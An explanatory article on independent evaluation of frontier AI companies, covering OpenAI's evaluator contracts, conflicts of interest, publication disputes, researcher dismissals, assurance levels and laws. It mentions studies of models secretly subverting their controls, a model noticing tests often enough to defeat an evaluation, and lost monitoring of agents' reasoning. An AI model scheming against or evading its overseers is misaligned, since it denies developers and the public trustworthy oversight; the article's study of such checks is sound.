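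OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Transluce and Goodfire build tools for understanding how models behave and what happens inside them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

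| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | One training run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
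| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task is the best defined. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that demanding tests do not lead models to try this, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Each claim could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish two reports on them, including any questions it could not assess.

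The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz points out that they are short pilots without access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and that none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

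ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they support its commitments under an accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, which is much vaguer than Altman's promise. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If that happens, it will be a better sign of OpenAI's intentions than the wording of the first contracts.

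### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Both companies chose their own evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat once did. This matters less if an evaluator can survive financially without the company it evaluates. METR, which the companies do not pay, announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August, so it would keep operating if Anthropic stopped inviting it. But it would lose its access, and without access it would have little to report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

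METR's critics also question its closeness to the people it assesses. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a charitable movement from which many AI safety organisations grew. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argues that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic. People who have worked at a frontier company know where to look for mistakes, and METR's reviews have been critical enough to show that it does not simply repeat the companies' views. But a shared background could still make reviewers less likely to question a company's strategy. If they already believe that careful people should build powerful AI before others do, they may find fault with a risk report without thinking to challenge the strategy behind it.

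Commercial evaluators have more ordinary conflicts. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its work, though Anthropic thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, which is a good sign of its independence, but an evaluator should not have to consider a takeover offer from the company it is assessing.

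There are also very few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Evaluators can give some of the reading to AI, but Ryan Greenblatt wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

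Random sampling is a partial answer. If 2% of a company's safety records contain a serious fault, a team of six that reads 150 random records has a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and can finish in a few days. But if only one record in 100,000 contains the fault, the team would need to read about 300,000 for the same chance. A small team can therefore check whether a company routinely follows its procedures, but it will probably miss a rare failure unless somebody tells it where to look.

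### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed.

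Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. A week after the talks shifted, Anthropic gave METR the terms it had promised in public. Anthropic's first negotiating position therefore seems to have been considerably more restrictive than its public one, at least for some evaluators.

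The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival, deliberately or not, but evaluators may need that knowledge to judge the risk. METR uses an information barrier, so even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. The companies have also discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures would reduce leaks, but staff may speak less freely in front of a company observer, and the ban would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

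Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule about interviews is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. This rule protects the company from rumours but makes human mistakes harder to report than technical ones. In the Hugging Face case, the most revealing facts about OpenAI concerned what its staff knew and how they responded to warnings.

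Evaluators have set out their own terms. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in its report on Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

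### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people, whom news reports identified as the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

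Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) includes both accounts. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

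OpenAI responded on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. In the same statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it promised to continue with its plans for outside evaluators.

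The public cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared, possibly for good legal reasons. All three had publicly criticised the speed of AI development or the company's conduct and kept their jobs at the time, which counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. But both sides agree that contact with outside evaluators was part of the dispute. Other employees now know that they can lose their jobs over such contact, but not exactly what is allowed, so the cautious ones will say less.

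OpenAI could reduce this damage without publishing anything confidential. It could write down what staff may tell evaluators and let someone outside management examine the evidence against the three dismissed researchers. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but all three researchers see the November arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

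### What a clean review is worth

Even an independent, well-informed evaluator may learn little if models behave differently when they notice a test. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo would have needed many more experiments to learn anything useful. Declining was more informative than a good score would have been, since readers might have taken the score at face value.

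This problem is one of the better arguments for letting evaluators work inside AI companies. Outsiders who have only the finished model must stage tests, but embedded evaluators can read records of what models did in ordinary work, when they had less reason to suspect a test. Apollo plans to do this at OpenAI. Goodfire looks for signs of a model's aims in its internal workings, which might also reveal something its behaviour does not. Neither approach fully solves the problem, because a capable model could come to suspect that someone is always watching.

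A weak review can also make people feel safer than they should. Suppose one in five risk reports contains a serious error. If a reviewer who would catch 90% of such errors finds nothing, the chance that the report contains one falls from 20% to about 2%. If the reviewer would catch only 30%, it falls to about 15%. The company can announce either way that an independent reviewer found no serious error, and most readers will not know which kind of reviewer it hired.

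In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show that difference. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, the highest, they check the company continuously, with methods designed to work even if somebody is trying to deceive them. Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to use confidential material to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many details are secret for good reasons and take an expert to interpret.

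Even METR's work at Anthropic falls well short of the highest level by this measure. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review methods would fail if a company tried to game them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so, but a method that relies on honesty gives the least protection against the companies that most need checking. The levels could also mislead people if companies used them in advertising, because they measure how thorough an audit was, and a company could do badly in a very thorough one.

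### Auditors on the company's own staff

A company could also build a stronger check of its own. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in 2023 that frontier AI companies need an internal audit team like those at banks and other large companies. The team would assess whether the company's handling of risk works, and report to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Employees who do not trust their own managers could also bring concerns to the team.

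Internal auditors can see nearly everything, stay for years and pose little danger to trade secrets. An internal audit team at OpenAI might have noticed before July that warnings from technical staff were not reliably reaching the leaders responsible for incidents. But a company hires and pays its internal auditors, just as Boeing hired and paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the regulator. Reporting directly to the board prevents managers from suppressing the auditors' findings, but it does not help if the board shares the chief executive's optimism. Schuett presents internal audit as an established practice that companies should adopt as a first step, and concedes that it might not be enough.

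### Ratings from public documents

Two non-profits assess the companies without being invited. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes the AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the five other companies got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people.

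SaferAI, based in France, rates companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. In late 2025 it scored twelve frameworks between 8% and 35%. It calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by learning from one another, but large gaps would remain. For example, most companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they considered acceptable.

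Unlike embedded evaluators, the assessors behind these ratings are independent, because the companies neither choose nor pay them. But they have less access to the companies. SaferAI can see that a company has promised a safeguard but not whether the safeguard is running, so Anthropic's missing biological-weapons filters would not have affected its score. The grades also depend on what the assessors value. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, so a company that defends its place in that race can expect a sceptical reading, although outside experts set the grades. And a score of 35% rates a document, not how likely the company is to cause a disaster.

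### What the law requires

Legal duties have grown quickly, but most of them concern what companies must publish. Only some require an outsider to check it.

| Instrument | Status | Main duties | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Safety framework and reports to regulators | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
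| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None required |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | Four safety measures | Independent evaluation, with no rules on how |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
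| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's and New York's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law in the US to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It could change the market for evaluators, because companies will need an auditor every year even when they expect unfavorable findings. But if auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less in that framework.

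Companies that sign the European code use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. There are so few evaluators that the second exception could apply often. Companies must also give evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues observe that the code does not define the word. OpenAI could therefore defend its terms for Apollo as appropriate, and Anthropic could defend its much more generous terms for METR the same way.

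Executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-page White House accord, which Donald Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI's November agreements show that it has had some effect. But nobody can enforce it, and a company could probably meet its terms by hiring a friendly evaluator for a few weeks.

Congress may replace it with something stronger. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in December, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as bank examiners work inside banks. That would settle who chooses the evaluators and give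 them a legal right to stay, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Who could stop a release

None of the evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a release or a training run, though they may still be useful. Gujarat's auditors couldn't close a plant either, but their reports went to a regulator that could. An evaluator's published warning can also alarm customers, investors and employees, but publication takes time. If METR learned tomorrow that a model was dangerous, a report in two months would be too late to affect a release planned for next week.

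The American government can intervene, but so far it has done so case by case, as with OpenAI's staggered release and the suspension of Anthropic's best models. Without a fixed procedure, an administration may block a safe model from a company it dislikes or allow a dangerous one from a company it favours. Evaluators' findings would be more useful to the government if it had to give reasons for its decisions.

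State officials have some influence through other laws. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, argues that OpenAI's non-profit parent still has full control over safety and security decisions and is accountable for how the company handled the Hugging Face attack. The parent's safety committee can halt a release, which gives it more immediate power than any outside evaluator. In November 2026 California also sued OpenAI, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would never show an evaluator it had invited, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

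### Hardly anyone checks the strategy

Almost all of these checks deal with claims about models. METR examines how dangerous Anthropic's models are, Apollo tests whether OpenAI's models subvert their controls, and SecureBio reviews how Anthropic assesses the danger from weapons. None of them is tasked with judging whether the Race to the Top or iterative deployment leaves the world better off. The Future of Life Institute's grade for existential safety comes closest, because it covers whether a company has a credible plan for AI smarter than people. But a company could have an excellent plan and still do harm by speeding up the race.

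Outside evaluators have good reasons not to judge a company's overall strategy. A researcher who can find signs of deception in training records has no special skill at predicting how Google or Congress will react to a new model. An evaluator who judged the whole strategy would also be giving a political opinion, and could lose credibility on technical questions. The companies have a less respectable reason to leave strategy out of the contracts, since they would find it far harder to accept that they should not be at the frontier than that one of their safeguards needs repair.

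Still, embedded evaluators could check several facts that the strategies depend on. They could read a company's messages around a release to see whether it moved the date forward because of a rival's plans. They could also measure how much computing power goes to safety research, a check that Anthropic cancelled earlier this year. METR's right to report on Anthropic's practices may already be broad enough to cover both checks.

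METR could also help compare each company's precautions with its rivals', which is the comparison companies are worst placed to make themselves. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it has seen inside more of these companies than almost anyone else. But it must keep each company's secrets, which limits how far it can combine what it knows, and stricter barriers between its teams reduce how much any one person there can compare. A government regulator with a legal right to the same records could make the comparison without the companies' permission.
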